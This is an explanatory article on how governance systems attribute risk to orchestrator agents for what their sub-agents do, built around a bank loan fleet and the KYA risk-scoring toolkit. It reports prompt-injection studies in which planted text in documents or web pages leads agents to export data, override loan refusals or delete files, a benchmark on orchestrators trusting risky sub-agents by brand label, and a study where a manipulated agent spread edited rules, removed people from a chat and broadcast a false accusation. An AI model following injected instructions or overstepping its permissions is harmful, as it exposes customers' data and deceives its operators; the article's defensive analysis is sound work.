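# Attributing Risk in Multi-Agent Delegation

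## What does it mean for one AI agent to answer for another?

In some AI systems, one agent breaks a task into parts and hands them to other agents. If one of those agents leaks data or misuses a tool, someone has to decide whether to record the failure against the agent that acted, the agent that gave it the work, or a person or company behind them both. Attribution means assigning an act or its consequences to one or more of these parties. One agent answers for another when a governance system lowers the first agent's standing because of what the second did or might do. The lower standing is an entry in a record, and it matters because people and programs act on it, for instance by sending the first agent's configuration to a human reviewer or denying that agent a tool.

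### Agents, orchestrators and delegation chains

An AI agent here is a large language model running inside software that lets it work in a loop. According to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), the agent plans how to make progress on a task, acts with whatever tools it has, observes the outcome and plans again. The tools allow it to open files, change records and send messages, which makes it useful but also lets it do damage.

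An orchestrator is an agent that breaks a task into parts and assigns them to other agents, called sub-agents. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives automated code review as an example. When a programmer submits a change, the orchestrator sends one sub-agent to look for security holes and others to check the tests, the style and the fit with the rest of the program. It then merges their reports into a single review.

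The main reason to divide work among agents is memory. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window, and its answers can get worse as the window fills. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* (2026) describes a customer-support agent that has to look up an order while diagnosing a technical fault. If the agent does the lookup itself, it takes in more than 2,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) of order history, most of which it does not need. A sub-agent can do the lookup instead and return a summary of 50 to 100 tokens. Garg's *The Orchestrator's Tax* (2026) argues that keeping material out of the context of the orchestrator, the agent that delegates the work, is the real value of a sub-agent, ahead of any gain in speed, though the argument is based on a single incident. Sub-agents can also search in parallel and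 specialise. An agent with more than 40 tools across three business platforms often picks the wrong one, and dividing the tools among specialists prevents much of this error.

Anthropic reports that multi-agent systems use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent would for an equivalent task, and that some teams spent months on elaborate multi-agent designs before finding that better instructions to one agent worked equally well. Reid and colleagues consulted companies in mid-2026 and found that few deliberately connected agents, with coding tools the main exception. Engineers are therefore working out how to charge for delegation before most organisations have agents delegate to one another.

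The short summaries that make delegation efficient also make accountability less clear, because an orchestrator that receives one does not see the pages its sub-agent read or the steps it took. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) describes the resulting split, in which the orchestrator has nominal authority but a poor view of its sub-agents' reasoning, while the sub-agent controls the operation but lacks the wider context. Neither clearly bears responsibility, and it is hard to say who should have noticed a problem.

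A delegation chain runs from the person who made the request, through each agent that passed work on, to the agent that acted. It can have many links because sub-agents may also delegate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) stresses that delegation transfers authority and responsibility as well as dividing up a task, which raises the question of who is accountable for the result. The paper warns that agents in a long chain may carry out any instruction that does not trigger a safety filter, so a small misreading at the top can pass down the chain unquestioned. Records often fail to show the chain. In an example from *Auditable Agents* (2026), the log includes agent B's call to an outside service but does not show that agent A started the task.

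A principal is a person, agent or service on whose behalf others act and to whom a governance system can attribute conduct. An orchestrator is both an agent of the person who gave it the task and a principal to its own sub-agents.

### A bank's loan fleet

*KYA* (Quadri, 2026) illustrates these relations with a scenario. KYA, short for Know Your Agents, is an open-source governance toolkit from Veldt Labs. It attributes risk to an orchestrator both in advance, for the agents it may call, and during operation, for what those agents do. In the scenario, a mid-size regional bank in the United States uses four agents to process loan applications. An underwriter, the employee who judges applications, gives each one to the Loan Triage Agent, the orchestrator, which calls the other three agents.

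| Agent | What it does | Who calls on it | Static risk score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan Triage | Coordinates the other agents and returns a result | The underwriter | 61 (high) |
| Document Verification | Reads uploaded documents and checks identities with an outside provider | Loan Triage | 42 (medium) |
| Sanctions Screening | Looks up applicants on a sanctions list | Loan Triage | 34 (medium) |
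| Risk Review | Applies credit policy and can flag an application for a human underwriter | Loan Triage | 77 (high) |

A static risk score is a number computed from an agent's configuration before the agent runs. Quadri's scale goes up to 100, where 30 to 59 is medium risk and 60 to 84 is high.

The bank operates all four agents. Quadri names no separate owner or configurer for any of them, so the simplest reading is that the bank is both and that its staff choose each agent's instructions, tools and permissions. The underwriter uses the agents but did not set them up. Document Verification is slightly less straightforward because Quadri scores it as a third-party product. Where a vendor runs the agent or its underlying model, Reid and colleagues treat the organisation and the vendor as jointly deploying one agent, with the organisation still having authority over the whole system. They also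 recommend tying every agent to a named owner who oversees its configuration and behaviour. In a real bank, the owner might be the fraud department for Document Verification and the credit department for Risk Review.

The fleet handles social security numbers, incomes, account details and copies of driving licences. Document Verification is also an edge agent, meaning a sub-agent that reads material from outside the system. Anyone who applies for a loan can give it text to read.

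### One incident, three questions

Quadri describes an incident in this fleet in which a loan application arrives with instructions hidden in its text. This attack, known as prompt injection, works when a model follows instructions in material it should only read. The Risk Review Agent then tries to use a tool that would export applicants' personal data outside the bank. The tool is not on the agent's permitted list, so the software refuses the call and records the attempt. If the refusal had failed and the data had gone out, the bank would have had to ask which agent caused the leak, whose trust or permissions should be reduced, and who must pay.

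On causation, the Risk Review Agent made the decision and is the nearest cause. But it would not have made that decision without the text the applicant planted, and it received the application because the Triage Agent passed it on. If Document Verification had read the same file and reported nothing odd, its silence would count as a cause too. *AUDITA* (2026) argues that such cases normally involve several contributing causes. Harm can have two causes, either of which would have been enough, or can follow from an omission, such as a supervisor's failure to order a halt, and responsibility is then a matter of degree. Even the main cause is hard to identify. *AUDITA* cites results from Who&When, a benchmark for tracing failures in multi-agent systems, where the best methods that use a model as judge named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step only 14.2% of the time. Reid and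 colleagues add the case in which many individually reasonable actions combine into a harmful one. No single step is decisive in that case, so an investigator can name only the whole group.

Trust depends more on how an agent is likely to handle the next application than on what happened with the last one. The Risk Review Agent has shown that a stranger's text can steer it, which is reason enough to restrict it until someone fixes the fault. The Triage Agent broke no rule, but it will send more applications down the same route tomorrow, and in Quadri's telling of the incident it loses trust too. The dishonest applicant did the most to cause the leak but has no trust score in the fleet to lower. Trust and causation are even more clearly separate in the original version of the incident, where both agents' scores fell even though the software had blocked the export and there was no leak to explain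 or loss to compensate.

Payment is different again, since software agents have no money. Customers whose data leaked would seek compensation from the bank, which might then seek it from a supplier. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) cites company law as a precedent, since the law can hold a firm liable as a single entity instead of pursuing its individual employees. The party that pays may therefore have taken no step in the chain. It is also not always obvious who should pay. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether responsibility should rest with an agent's owner, the user whose request triggered it or the organisation that deployed it, a choice that legal doctrines on delegation will have to settle. The underwriter is also at risk. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* warns that people at the boundary of an automated system can end up absorbing liability for failures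 they could not have prevented.

Confusing these answers has practical consequences. If a bank took the Triage Agent's lower trust score as proof that the agent caused the leak, it would start its repairs in the wrong place. If a court treated the score, which is a safety precaution, as an admission of liability, every operator would have a reason to stop keeping such scores.

### What an agent could do and what it has tried to do

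Quadri distinguishes what an agent could do, given its definition, from what it has tried to do that it should not have. The first is visible in the configuration, and the static score rises when an agent has more tools that can change records, handles more sensitive data or acts without human approval, among other factors. The second appears only at runtime, as signals, which are recorded instances of misbehaviour such as an attempt to use a forbidden tool. Two agents can have the same static score even if one is idle and the other has tried to call a privileged tool fifty times in the past hour.

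Motor insurance is a rough parallel. An insurer sets a premium from the type of car and the driver's history before the driver goes anywhere, whereas penalty points follow an offence and eventually expire. Penalty points don't help price the risk of a new driver, but they can reflect an offence in March that a premium fixed in January does not.

The same reasoning applies to agents. Their configurations seldom change and a reviewer can inspect them in advance, so it makes sense to count risky configuration against an agent before deployment. In Quadri's scheme, a high static score puts the agent in a queue for closer review, and a score of 85 or more requires explicit approval. For an orchestrator, part of that score can be a delegation premium, which is points added for the agents it may call. These points are a fairly rough forecast. Quadri states that the weights come from expert judgement,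 the governance literature and observation of simulated attacks, and that nobody has calibrated them against real incidents.

Misbehaviour, by contrast, is an event, so the penalty for it should come when it happens and fade if the agent then behaves well. KYA does this with a trust counter, a running score that starts at 50 out of 100, falls with each signal of misbehaviour and recovers over time. A runtime debit is a deduction from the orchestrator's counter when a sub-agent produces such a signal. The trust scale runs opposite to the risk scale, so a high trust score is good. In a code example on the package page for Veldt Labs' *veldt-kya*, once an agent's trust falls below 45, five points under the starting score, the software immediately blocks it from changing a budget, without waiting for a human operator.

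### Why scoring agents one at a time falls short

A score based only on an agent's own tools will underrate an orchestrator. The Loan Triage Agent has no administrative tools, and on its own it appears only to forward files. But it can call the Risk Review Agent, which has access to financial data and, in Quadri's scoring, a tool for overriding decisions. The Triage Agent's capabilities therefore include at least some of what it can get the Risk Review Agent to do. Eight of the Triage Agent's 61 points reflect this, and without them it would drop from the high band to the medium one.

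Adding the sub-agents' scores to the orchestrator's would instead overstate the orchestrator's risk. The Triage Agent can request an override but cannot perform one, and the sub-agent's permission checks may block the request. The orchestrator's actual reach lies somewhere between its own tools and the combined tools of everything it can call, depending on how readily the sub-agents comply.

Runtime records have a similar gap. In the pattern that Anthropic describes, a sub-agent handles one bounded task, returns its result and terminates. If a bad mark is recorded only against that running copy, it applies to something that will never run again, and the orchestrator can start a new copy with a clean record. Persistent names for sub-agents would only partly help. If an orchestrator sent poisoned material to five different sub-agents and each then misbehaved once, the records would show one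 minor bad mark for each sub-agent and none for the orchestrator. The individual scores would not reveal the common source.

Attributing the risk to the orchestrator addresses that problem, but a deeper one remains. Reid and colleagues observe that individually safe agents do not necessarily make up a safe system, because some failures arise only from how agents interact over many rounds. Attributing such a failure to the orchestrator still places it on one agent, though a better-placed one. Reid and colleagues propose testing all the agents together in a controlled environment, in the configuration the organisation intends to deploy.

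## How can a harmless-looking orchestrator do harm through its sub-agents?

An orchestrator with no dangerous tools can contribute to harm in three ways. Its sub-agents may have dangerous tools. An outsider may corrupt an edge agent, whose report then misleads the orchestrator into telling a different sub-agent to do something harmful. Or the orchestrator may choose an unsafe sub-agent over a safer one for a poor reason, such as the name of the model behind it. These cases differ in who or what is to blame and in how to fix them, but they are easy to confuse because a check of the orchestrator alone may find nothing wrong in any of them.

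Blame depends partly on what information the orchestrator had. An orchestrator is careless if it took a step despite having evidence against it, or skipped an easy check. It is deceived if someone falsified the information it relied on. It is a conduit if it passed material along without deciding anything about it. These terms describe how information moved through software, not states of mind. Sometimes none of the terms fits, and the fault lies with the people who connected the orchestrator to its sub-agents.

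### Dangerous powers one call away

The Loan Triage Agent cannot override a decision itself, but it can ask the Risk Review Agent to do so. Quadri describes the Risk Review Agent in one place as working without human approval and in another as partly supervised, so it is unclear whether a person would see an override before it took effect.

Suppose the bank tells the Triage Agent to clear a backlog before the end of the month. The Triage Agent finds forty applications on hold for missing proof of income and asks the Risk Review Agent to override the holds. The Risk Review Agent does so, and the bank lends to forty people whose income nobody has checked. No attacker is involved, no information is false, and both agents use only tools on their permitted lists, so a system that waits for signals of misbehaviour might record nothing. The danger is visible only in advance, in the list of agents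 the Triage Agent can call and the tools those agents hold.

The Triage Agent was careless if the files explained why the holds were there. Otherwise, the careless party was whoever gave a queue-management agent permission to request overrides. Withdrawing that permission or requiring a person to approve each override would fix the problem. Filtering the applicants' documents or switching to a better model would leave the permission in place.

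An orchestrator's powers can be dangerous even if they don't include changing anything. Quadri's second example is a hospital fleet whose orchestrator reads patients' symptoms and calls agents that suggest diagnoses, look up health records and check for drug interactions. None of these agents is authorized to edit a record, but through them the orchestrator can access private medical data and influence the nurse or doctor who reads the suggestions.

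An organisation that runs every agent itself can find such combinations by reading its own configurations. Reid and colleagues call this arrangement singular governance. They distinguish it from federated governance, where several organisations bring agents into a shared environment under agreed rules, and from open environments, which have no central authority. Once a sub-agent belongs to another company, the bank may know what it can ask that sub-agent to do but not which other agents the sub-agent can call.

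### A clean orchestrator and a corrupted edge agent

In a different case, an applicant uploads a payslip containing text written for an AI agent to read. The Document Verification Agent reads it and writes in its summary that the bank has already approved an exception for this customer. The Triage Agent sees only the summary and asks the Risk Review Agent to apply the exception, which means overriding a refusal. The applicant had no access to the Risk Review Agent, and the Document Verification Agent cannot override anything. The fraud worked because the Triage Agent was authorized to make the request.

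Computer security researchers call this the confused deputy problem. Norm Hardy described it in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run. The compiler had permission to write files in a protected directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The compiler was a deputy because it held authority from one party and used it for another. The permission check did not prevent the overwrite because the compiler was allowed to write there. Likewise, the Triage Agent would pass a check on whether it may request an override.

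Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, measured how often a deliberate attack of this kind succeeds. The paper first appeared in December 2025 as *Tipping the Dominos*, and later versions kept the main figures. The researchers attacked systems built with Magentic-One, LangManus and OWL, three widely used frameworks. They arranged the agents in five topologies, or patterns of who passes work to whom, and tested each one on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. The attacker could only send ordinary queries and plant content where an edge agent would come across it, and could not impersonate an agent or read the agents' messages. An attack on a whole system counted as successful only if the system carried out the planted instruction.

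Success rates ranged from 40% to 78% across 180 configurations, each run 50 times. The 78% rate came from instructions that only diverted the system, for example to look at irrelevant files. Instructions to do damage, such as deleting files, succeeded 40% to 72% of the time.

| Topology | Diverting instructions | Harmful instructions | Harmful instructions, attacker ignorant of topology |
|---|---|---|---|
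| Star (one central agent linked to the others) | 56–78% | 48–72% | 6–10% |
| Tree (work passes down through levels) | 56–78% | 46–68% | 0–8% |
| Ring (agents in a closed loop) | 50–70% | 42–66% | 4–8% |
| Chain (agents in a line) | 46–70% | 40–62% | 2–8% |
| Mesh (many cross-links) | 42–66% | 42–56% | 2–8% |

Vulnerability depended most on the choice of model and least on the framework. Star and tree topologies were the most vulnerable, which Liang and colleagues attribute to central agents that relay instructions to many others with little loss. The loan fleet is a star with the Triage Agent at its center.

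The last column shows how much the attack depended on knowing the system's layout. Keeping the layout secret is still weak protection, because the agents' ordinary answers revealed enough about their roles for an outsider to reconstruct it. The cause of the drop is also in some doubt, because an earlier version of the paper attributed the same figures to removing a planning component from the attack, while the later version attributes them to removing knowledge of the layout.

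Liang and colleagues also measured how often the edge agent passed on the planted instruction, and found rates of 56% to 94%. Attacks on whole systems succeeded less often, which suggests that later agents stopped some of these instructions, though often not enough of them.

Crescendo and Pop-up, two established attacks designed for single agents, succeeded between 37% and 77% of the time against single agents and 0% of the time against the three multi-agent frameworks. The comparison is uneven because an attack on a single agent counted as a success if the agent clicked a malicious pop-up or gave a wrong answer, while an attack on a multi-agent system had to cause a harmful action such as deleting a file. Still, a company that tested its fleet with only these two attacks could wrongly conclude that the fleet was safe.

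The later version of the paper adds tests on two real applications, a research assistant and a financial trading system, where the attack succeeded in 17 of 20 scenarios. This 85% success rate can't be compared with the earlier range because the attacker could revise its attempt up to ten times in each scenario. In two of the three failures, the planted content ended up in saved reports that no agent read again. In the third, the exposed agent received mostly numbers, which left little room for misleading text. For the same reason, a Document Verification Agent that returned only fixed fields, such as a name, a date and whether the identity matched, would presumably give a dishonest applicant much less room to insert misleading text than one that wrote free-form summaries.

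All three models in the main experiment date from mid-2025 or earlier, and vulnerability varies widely among other models. *ATLAS*, which tested another attack designed for multi-agent systems, reports a success rate of 85.9% across four target models, but Claude Opus 4.6 resisted 99.3% of attacks. Newer or larger models were not always safer, since attacks succeeded 62.9% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 38.6% against GPT-4o-mini. The range of 40% to 78% is good evidence that a corrupted edge agent can lead a system into harm, but it doesn't reliably predict how often that would happen with current models.

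One demonstration in *Don't Trust Your Upstream* helps in assigning blame. Content planted on a web page led a LangManus system to delete a file. The supervising agent forwarded the browsing agent's report, so it was a conduit. The planning agent then concluded that the deletion was part of the task and assigned it to another agent, so it was deceived. In the loan fleet, the Triage Agent both supervises and plans, so it could be a conduit if it forwards a summary, or deceived if it works out a new request from the summary.

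Liang and colleagues also found that agents accept the output of earlier agents without checking it. An orchestrator can check that output only if it has something to compare it with. If it receives only a hundred-token summary, with no access to the original document and no other agent to give a second reading, the system's design is at fault, not the orchestrator. Whether a deceived orchestrator should still lose trust is a separate question.

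### What T-Guard's 94.8% measures

Liang and colleagues propose a defence called T-Guard. They describe it as a conceptual design and tested a prototype. One component compares what an edge agent saw with what it reported, to detect signs of manipulation. Another uses these results and the system's topology to keep a trust score for every agent. A third prevents agents with low scores from taking risky actions, such as changing important files, reading sensitive data or contacting other agents. The last revises the rules as new attacks appear.

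The T-Guard prototype blocked an average of 94.8% of attacks across the five topologies. In every row of the results, the blocking rate and the remaining success rate add up to exactly 100%, so attacks that would have failed anyway count as blocked. The success rate was about 48% without T-Guard and 5.2% with it, which means T-Guard stopped roughly 89% of the attacks that would have succeeded. The tests used only Magentic-One with GPT-4o, the most resistant of the three models.

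False alarms matter too, because T-Guard restricts agents because of them. In a separate test on edge agents, it wrongly flagged about 3.5% of harmless inputs. At that rate, if a bank received 1,000 harmless documents a day, about 35 would count against the agents that handled them.

### Choosing the wrong delegate

The Triage Agent in Quadri's fleet has only one agent to call for each job, so it cannot choose badly. Suppose the bank adds a second risk reviewer from another vendor and runs both. One reviewer recommends overriding a loan refusal, while the other points out that the applicant's income does not support the loan. The Triage Agent follows the recommendation to override because that reviewer is in its own model family, according to the list of available agents.

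*Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) introduces TrustFork, a benchmark built around choices like this. It has 1,890 tasks based on 30 risk scenarios, such as a clean-up tool that deletes more than the user wanted. In each task, an orchestrator has four sub-agents. Three work for the user, and the fourth privately aims to ignore risks, carry out the attack built into the scenario or win authority for itself. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so any damage must come through a sub-agent it authorised.

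The tasks also vary the information the orchestrator gets about its sub-agents. It may see nothing about a sub-agent's identity, or it may see a label, true or false, that gives the sub-agent's model name, its tier (top-of-range or economy) or whether it comes from the orchestrator's own model family. Some tasks require the orchestrator to consult two or all four sub-agents, while others let it stop after one.

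Mao and colleagues tested eight orchestrator models, two each from the GPT-5.6, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families. They used three harnesses (the software that carries messages and tool calls between a model and its surroundings) but did not run every model in every harness. They tested 16 combinations of model and harness, with 27,826 valid runs in total.

The study's main measure is how often the risky sub-agent "captures operational authority". This happens when the orchestrator adopts the risky sub-agent's recommendation, or lets that sub-agent carry out the work, even though another sub-agent returned evidence against the recommendation. The rate averaged 72.0%, ranging from 48.0% for MiniMax-M3 in one harness to 100% for Kimi-K2.6 in another.

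These percentages cover only runs in which contradicting evidence came back. Such evidence was missing in 73.2% of tasks when the orchestrator had no minimum number of sub-agents to consult. Authority persisted after contradiction in 760 runs by the benchmark's own tally, under 3% of the total. Capture also does not always lead to harm, as Kimi-K2.6 had one of the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task, so the capture rate is better read as a measure of misplaced trust than of harm. Another language model judged the runs, and it agreed with human experts about capture in 92.7% of a sample of 96.

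The orchestrator obtained the risky sub-agent's response in 25.9% of tasks with true family labels and 74.6% with reversed labels. The share of tasks in which that response determined what the system did rose much less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

Even these differences may come partly from the underlying models, not only from the labels. Each scenario has 63 tasks, one for each combination of the seven kinds of label, three private goals and three consultation rules. Each combination appears with only one of four possible sets of models, and in the paper's illustrative pairs, the set of models changes along with the label.

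When the orchestrator had to consult all four sub-agents, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks where some sub-agent gave it, down from 63.8%. But the share in which the risk spread further fell by only five percentage points. When a sub-agent recommended something dangerous, a safer response was available in 84.0% of tasks but decided the outcome in 25.0%. The orchestrator still preferred the risky response 24.0% of the time after a correction from a model in the same family as the risky sub-agent, compared with 3.3% after one from a different family.

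An orchestrator that receives evidence against a plan and goes ahead because it prefers a label is careless. An orchestrator that never received the evidence is harder to judge. It may have consulted too few sub-agents, which is careless if it had reason to doubt the answer, or the harness may have failed to return the sub-agents' answers. Even when the software had started every sub-agent the orchestrator asked for, a safer response reached the orchestrator in 65.6% of tasks in the OpenCode harness and only 20.0% in OpenClaw. Whoever built or chose the harness is responsible for that failure. If an attacker forged the labels, the orchestrator was deceived about whom it was dealing with, but it could still be careless about the evidence.

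Mao and colleagues tried three defences, all with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. When the system certified that the labels were true, harm at the end of the task rose in every harness, most of all in OpenCode, where the score went from 17.6 to 24.1 out of 100. A genuine label shows which model a sub-agent runs on, but not whether someone has given it a bad goal. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, though final harm rose slightly in two of the three harnesses.

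The third defence, a compulsory check before any change to files, helped in two harnesses but not in OpenClaw, where too few answers came back for the check to use. In OpenCode, it increased the time per task from 153 to 341 seconds. The check comes early because late corrections achieve little. Risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% when it came afterwards.

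### Agents that set one another off

In the experiments above, every agent has a fixed role. *Agents of Chaos* describes a looser arrangement, in which twenty researchers spent two weeks probing six agents that had email accounts, shared chat channels and wide control over their own machines. None of the agents was in charge of the others, so one could influence another only by writing to it.

In one case, an outsider persuaded an agent called Ash to adopt a set of rules that the outsider could later edit. Following the edited rules, Ash tried to talk another agent, Flux, into shutting down, and removed several people from the chat server. It also shared the rules, unprompted, with a third agent, Jarvis. The study documents no resulting misconduct by Flux or Jarvis, so it is stronger evidence that one agent could spread a corrupted instruction than that others would obey it. Ash was deceived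 about the rules, and Jarvis would have had little reason to suspect a document from a fellow agent.

In another case, a researcher who did not own the agents told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages. The agents kept replying for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens, and Flux set up a recurring job to check for new messages indefinitely. Each message prompted the next, so a rule that blamed each agent for what it triggered in the other would blame both repeatedly. The researcher who started the exchange is a better candidate for blame.

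Ash also sent a false accusation about a named person to its whole mailing list after a researcher posed as its owner. It tried to post the accusation on a social network for agents too, but could not because the account was suspended. According to the study, the accusation damaged the person's reputation among the agents and the public, and researchers complained about spam.

Contact between agents also prevented some misconduct. One agent refused to broadcast a disguised malicious message to others. An agent called Doug had turned down a researcher's request to move a file, but a second agent, Mira, had agreed to it. Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and Mira said that it would stop complying. But agreement between agents is not always a real check. When someone emailed the pair claiming that their owner's accounts had been stolen, both correctly dismissed the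 message, but both checked it by asking the very account that the email described as stolen, so the second agent's check had the same flaw as the first's.

### Topology attacks and attribution evasion

Two of the threats Quadri lists apply to orchestrators. In a topology attack, an adversary compromises an exposed edge agent, whose influence spreads to a clean orchestrator that produces no signals of its own. The planted payslip is an example, and Quadri cites the 40% to 78% success rates from Liang and colleagues as evidence of the danger. In attribution evasion, the record attributes misbehaviour to the sub-agent that carried it out, which Quadri calls the puppet, and so hides the orchestrator responsible.

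Evasion need not be deliberate. It happens by default in any system that records signals only against the agent that acted. Neither definition covers the backlog of forty loans, where nobody attacked the system and no agent produced a signal. They also don't cover an orchestrator that trusts a sub-agent because of its label, unless the sub-agent's misbehaviour is later recorded.

The two definitions also differ on the orchestrator's role, which is victim in a topology attack and responsible party in attribution evasion. The same log entry can fit both. For example, it might show that the Triage Agent called the Risk Review Agent, which then tried to use a forbidden tool. A planted document may have misled the Triage Agent, or someone at the bank may have configured it to reach the tool through another agent. KYA lowers the Triage Agent's trust score in either case. Quadri tested this response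 on the loan fleet by reproducing the attack from Liang and colleagues. To tell the two cases apart, an investigator would need to know what the Triage Agent had read before the call and who had last changed its instructions.

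## How can a risk score charge an orchestrator for the agents it may call?

KYA calculates its static risk score by adding points for features of an agent's configuration, multiplying the sum if certain features occur together, and capping the result at 100. Delegation can raise the score in three ways. The delegation premium adds points for risky agents that an orchestrator may call, another factor adds points for long delegation chains, and a multiplier applies to some orchestrators that can call three or more agents.

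### From configuration to score

Every agent starts with 5 points. The scorer adds 4 points for each tool that can change records, 8 for each tool reserved for administrators, 6 for general write access and 12 for the power to override decisions. It adds no further points if a person must approve the agent's actions, 15 if a person only monitors the agent, and 30 if the agent works without oversight.

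For data sensitivity, the scorer counts only the most sensitive kind of data an agent handles. An agent with access to personal data (15 points) and health data (30 points) gets 30, on the reasoning that the health data makes it high-stakes. The scorer adds up the points for technical powers, because an agent that can both execute code (20) and use a command shell (25) is more dangerous than one that can do only one of these. Many factors have caps.

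A sum can miss dangers that arise from combinations, so KYA also has a list of multipliers. An agent that executes code and accepts text from users gets a multiplier of 1.5, since a user could smuggle in commands. An agent that changes live records without supervision gets 1.3. No multiplier can be less than 1, and their product can't exceed 2. If A is the sum of the points, and m₁, m₂ and so on are the multipliers that apply, then:

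score = min(100, A × min(2, m₁ × m₂ × …))

The result falls into one of four buckets: low (0–29), medium (30–59), high (60–84) or critical (85–100). Quadri scored six sample agents with and without the multipliers, and two of them moved up a bucket. One of these, an agent that ran code on user input under human supervision, went from 63 (high) to 94 (critical).

The ceiling of 100 matters for delegation because it is fairly easy to reach, and an agent already there can't have a premium added to its score. The package page from Veldt Labs shows a score of 100 for an agent that can search documents, query a database, write data and override decisions, with a person in the loop and access to personal data. The published weights for those features total 42, and even the maximum multiplier would raise that to just 84. The rest must come from elsewhere, probably from the two sets of regulations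 the agent falls under and the lack of any record of approval or audits, which KYA also treats as risks. An orchestrator configured like this would score 100 whether it could call one dangerous agent or ten.

### The premium, the chain and the multiplier

For each agent that an orchestrator may call, the premium adds points according to that agent's risk bucket, but only after enough of its behaviour has been seen. This condition is the observation gate. The total can't exceed 25:

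premium = min(25, sum of the points for each sub-agent past the gate)

In Quadri's example, a high-risk sub-agent adds 8 points. Neither Quadri nor Veldt Labs' package page gives the points for the other buckets or the number of observations the gate requires, so an operator would have to find both in the source code.

The chain-depth factor, also capped at 25, depends on the length of the longest delegation chain that starts from the orchestrator. An orchestrator with one sub-agent gets the same points as one with twelve if none of those sub-agents can delegate further. The factor ignores how dangerous the agents on the chain are. The premium accounts for danger but appears to cover only agents the orchestrator can call directly. A dangerous agent two steps away would then affect the premium only if it raised the score of the agent in between enough to change that agent's bucket.

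The multiplier is 1.2 and applies to any orchestrator that came from a marketplace and can call at least three agents, whether those agents are harmless or dangerous. In Quadri's test, it raised one such orchestrator's score from 57 to 68, or from medium to high. Connecting the third sub-agent therefore added 11 points to its score, before any premium.

The multipliers apply to the whole sum, including the premium. An 8-point premium becomes 9.6 points with a multiplier of 1.2 and 16 points with the maximum multiplier of 2. A full premium of 25 can add up to 50 points to the final score.

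### What the Loan Triage Agent pays

The Risk Review Agent adds a premium of 8 to the Loan Triage Agent's score, raising it from 53 to 61. The Loan Triage Agent's other two sub-agents are both medium-risk and seem to add nothing, either because medium-risk agents carry no points or because these two had not yet passed the gate.

Suppose the bank connected more high-risk agents, each adding 8 points, and nothing else about the Triage Agent changed.

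| High-risk sub-agents | Points before the cap | Premium | Triage Agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 53 (medium) |
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 61 (high) |
| 2 | 16 | 16 | 69 (high) |
| 3 | 24 | 24 | 77 (high) |
| 4 | 32 | 25 | 78 (high) |
| 5 | 40 | 25 | 78 (high) |

The fourth high-risk agent adds one point and the fifth adds none. The cap stops a long list of sub-agents from outweighing everything else in the score, which is reasonable if an orchestrator seldom uses most of the agents on its list. But the premium alone can therefore never turn a medium-risk orchestrator into a critical one, since the highest medium score of 59 plus the maximum premium of 25 is only 84. A bank that wanted to require explicit approval for any orchestrator that can call five override-capable agents would need a separate rule.

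The Triage Agent would score much higher if the bank had obtained it from a marketplace. Its origin would add 15 points, and its three sub-agents would trigger the 1.2 multiplier. Assuming that its current score of 61 includes no points for origin and no multiplier, the new score would be (61 + 15) × 1.2, or about 91, which is critical.

The premium also seems to miss the most exposed sub-agent, Document Verification. Its score is 42, and 40 of that comes from the starting points, its third-party origin and its access to personal data. KYA's published weights add another 15 points for agents that read user uploads, but the 42 can't include these unless an unlisted credit offsets them. With them, the agent would score 57 and still be medium-risk. A sub-agent can therefore be the most likely source of trouble and add little or nothing to its orchestrator's score, because the buckets combine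 how exposed an agent is with how much damage it could do.

### Where the published scores disagree

Quadri gives two conflicting accounts of the Risk Review Agent's oversight, but the agent's score is 77 in both. No oversight adds 30 points, while partial, or hybrid, oversight adds only 10. A 1.25 multiplier applies in both cases, so the points before multiplication should total about 62. With no oversight, the listed points total 68 even without the starting 5, which would give a score of at least 85 and make the agent critical. With hybrid oversight, they total 59 including the starting points, or about 74 after multiplication, and minor factors could account for the remaining few points. Hybrid oversight is therefore more plausible. If the agent had no oversight, the Triage Agent's score should include the premium for a critical sub-agent, whatever its size.

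The hospital fleet has a similar problem. Quadri scores the hospital's Diagnosis Suggestion Agent at 84 and calls it critical, though the critical bucket starts at 85. An operator may lower that threshold, but Quadri doesn't mention doing so here. The hospital's orchestrator scores 70, and Quadri attributes its high rating to the premium for a critical sub-agent. It is unclear whether Quadri applied the premium for a critical agent or for a high-risk one, so we can't use this example to compare the two.

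Quadri also describes the undefended Triage Agent in the attack test as looking clean with a score of 61. But 61 is in the high bucket and already includes the premium, one of the two defences under test. The undefended score should have been 53. These discrepancies don't change the formula, but they mean the worked scores illustrate how the premium is supposed to work and can't confirm that the software produces those numbers.

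### Waiting before charging

The observation gate keeps an orchestrator's risk score from rising because of sub-agents about which little is known. Quadri ran a control test in which an orchestrator delegated to clean, brand-new agents, and reports that the gate prevented false positives. Without the gate, a team that replaced an old sub-agent with a safer new one could see its orchestrator's score rise only because the replacement had no history.

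The drawback is that the gate adds nothing to the orchestrator's score during the period when a new sub-agent is least understood. If the bank connected the Risk Review Agent today, the Triage Agent's score would stay at 53 until the gate opened, and the agent would miss the review queue just when a review could still prevent harm. This delay is odd because much of the danger is visible from the start. The override tool is listed in the Risk Review Agent's configuration, so it can be identified before the agent has been observed at all.

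The gate is also inconsistent with the rest of KYA's scoring. KYA adds 8 points to an agent's own score if the agent is less than seven days old, and adds points for missing audits or unknown sources of input, on the principle that what nobody has checked may be dangerous. Being new therefore raises a sub-agent's own score but exempts its orchestrator from the premium.

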